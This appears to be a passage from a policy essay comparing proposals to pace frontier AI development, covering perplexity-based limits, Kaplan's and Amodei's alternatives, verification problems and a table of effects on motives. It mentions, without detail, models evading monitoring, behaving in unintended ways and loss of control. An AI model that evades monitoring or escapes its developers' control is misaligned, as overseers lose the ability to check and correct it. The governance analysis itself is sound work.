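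Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures on 4 December. But he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage when it learns to solve problems through rewards. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with Anthropic's own index of their overall capability.

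| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. A company could change its training to make the perplexity look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Companies are also hard to compare because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score depends on the test data and on how each company divides text into tokens.

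Kaplan would combine several measures instead. He suggests testing finished models, checking how well they can evade monitoring and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and a company would wait before using a new model to help build its successor. These measures are harder to reduce to one number, but a company would find it harder to cheat on all of them at once.

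An agreed measure would still have to be enforced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's plan leaves open which safety milestone companies must reach, how to measure it and who would verify it. A single company's promises are also hard to verify. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or could check the new one.

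Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants legal limits on AI because one company can defeat a voluntary agreement by breaking it. Portfolio reports that under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory with roughly an employee's access, much as supervisors do in banks. A regulator could block a dangerous model. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop further capabilities.

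American law could not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Qian argues that many Americans would never think the lead was large enough, because their fear comes less from measured gaps than from selective evidence that China is catching up. In 2026, staff of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement acknowledging that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they believe the tools to coordinate do not yet exist.

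If governments could verify a common limit, it would reduce fear by making sudden breakthroughs less likely, and it would make a decisive advantage harder to gain. But secretly breaking the limit would become more valuable, because everyone else would have stopped. A company could also obey the limit while looking for better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then jump ahead when the limit rose.

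The proposed milestones mostly concern whether people can understand and monitor AI, which matters most for preventing loss of control. A model that obeys every order and that its owner can monitor perfectly could meet these milestones and still carry out a cyberattack when its owner asks. Limiting each model's ability also does not limit how many copies an owner runs. To prevent destructive use, the required safeguards would have to restrict the owner as well as the AI, for example by having outside evaluators check how the military and senior executives use it.

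### Effects on the four motives

The proposals differ most in how they affect fear. The table assumes that governments or companies carry out each one reasonably well.

| Proposal and the control it would produce | Gain | Fear | Threats | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM: a few great powers that check one another | Weaker, because a monopoly is harder to win | Stronger if warnings are unreliable | Stronger, because states must be ready to carry out sabotage | Little effect from sabotage, some from controls on chips and theft |
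| Demonstrated restraint: one leader that rivals can tolerate | Weaker only if the promise truly binds the leader | Weaker | Weaker where survival is at stake, but lesser threats remain | No effect |
| Joint project: one shared owner | Weaker among members, stronger for anyone who captures it | Weaker among members, stronger among outsiders | Weaker among members, but outsiders face a dominant owner | Fewer suppliers for terrorists, but little defence against a malicious captor |
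| Rideout: any number of owners | Weaker, because attacks achieve less | Weaker, unless only one side is protected | Weaker, because victims can refuse | Motive unchanged, but attacks do less harm |
| Capability limits: several owners under one ceiling | Weaker, unless someone cheats | Weaker if everyone can verify the limit | Little effect with existing systems | Future tools are weaker, but existing ones remain |
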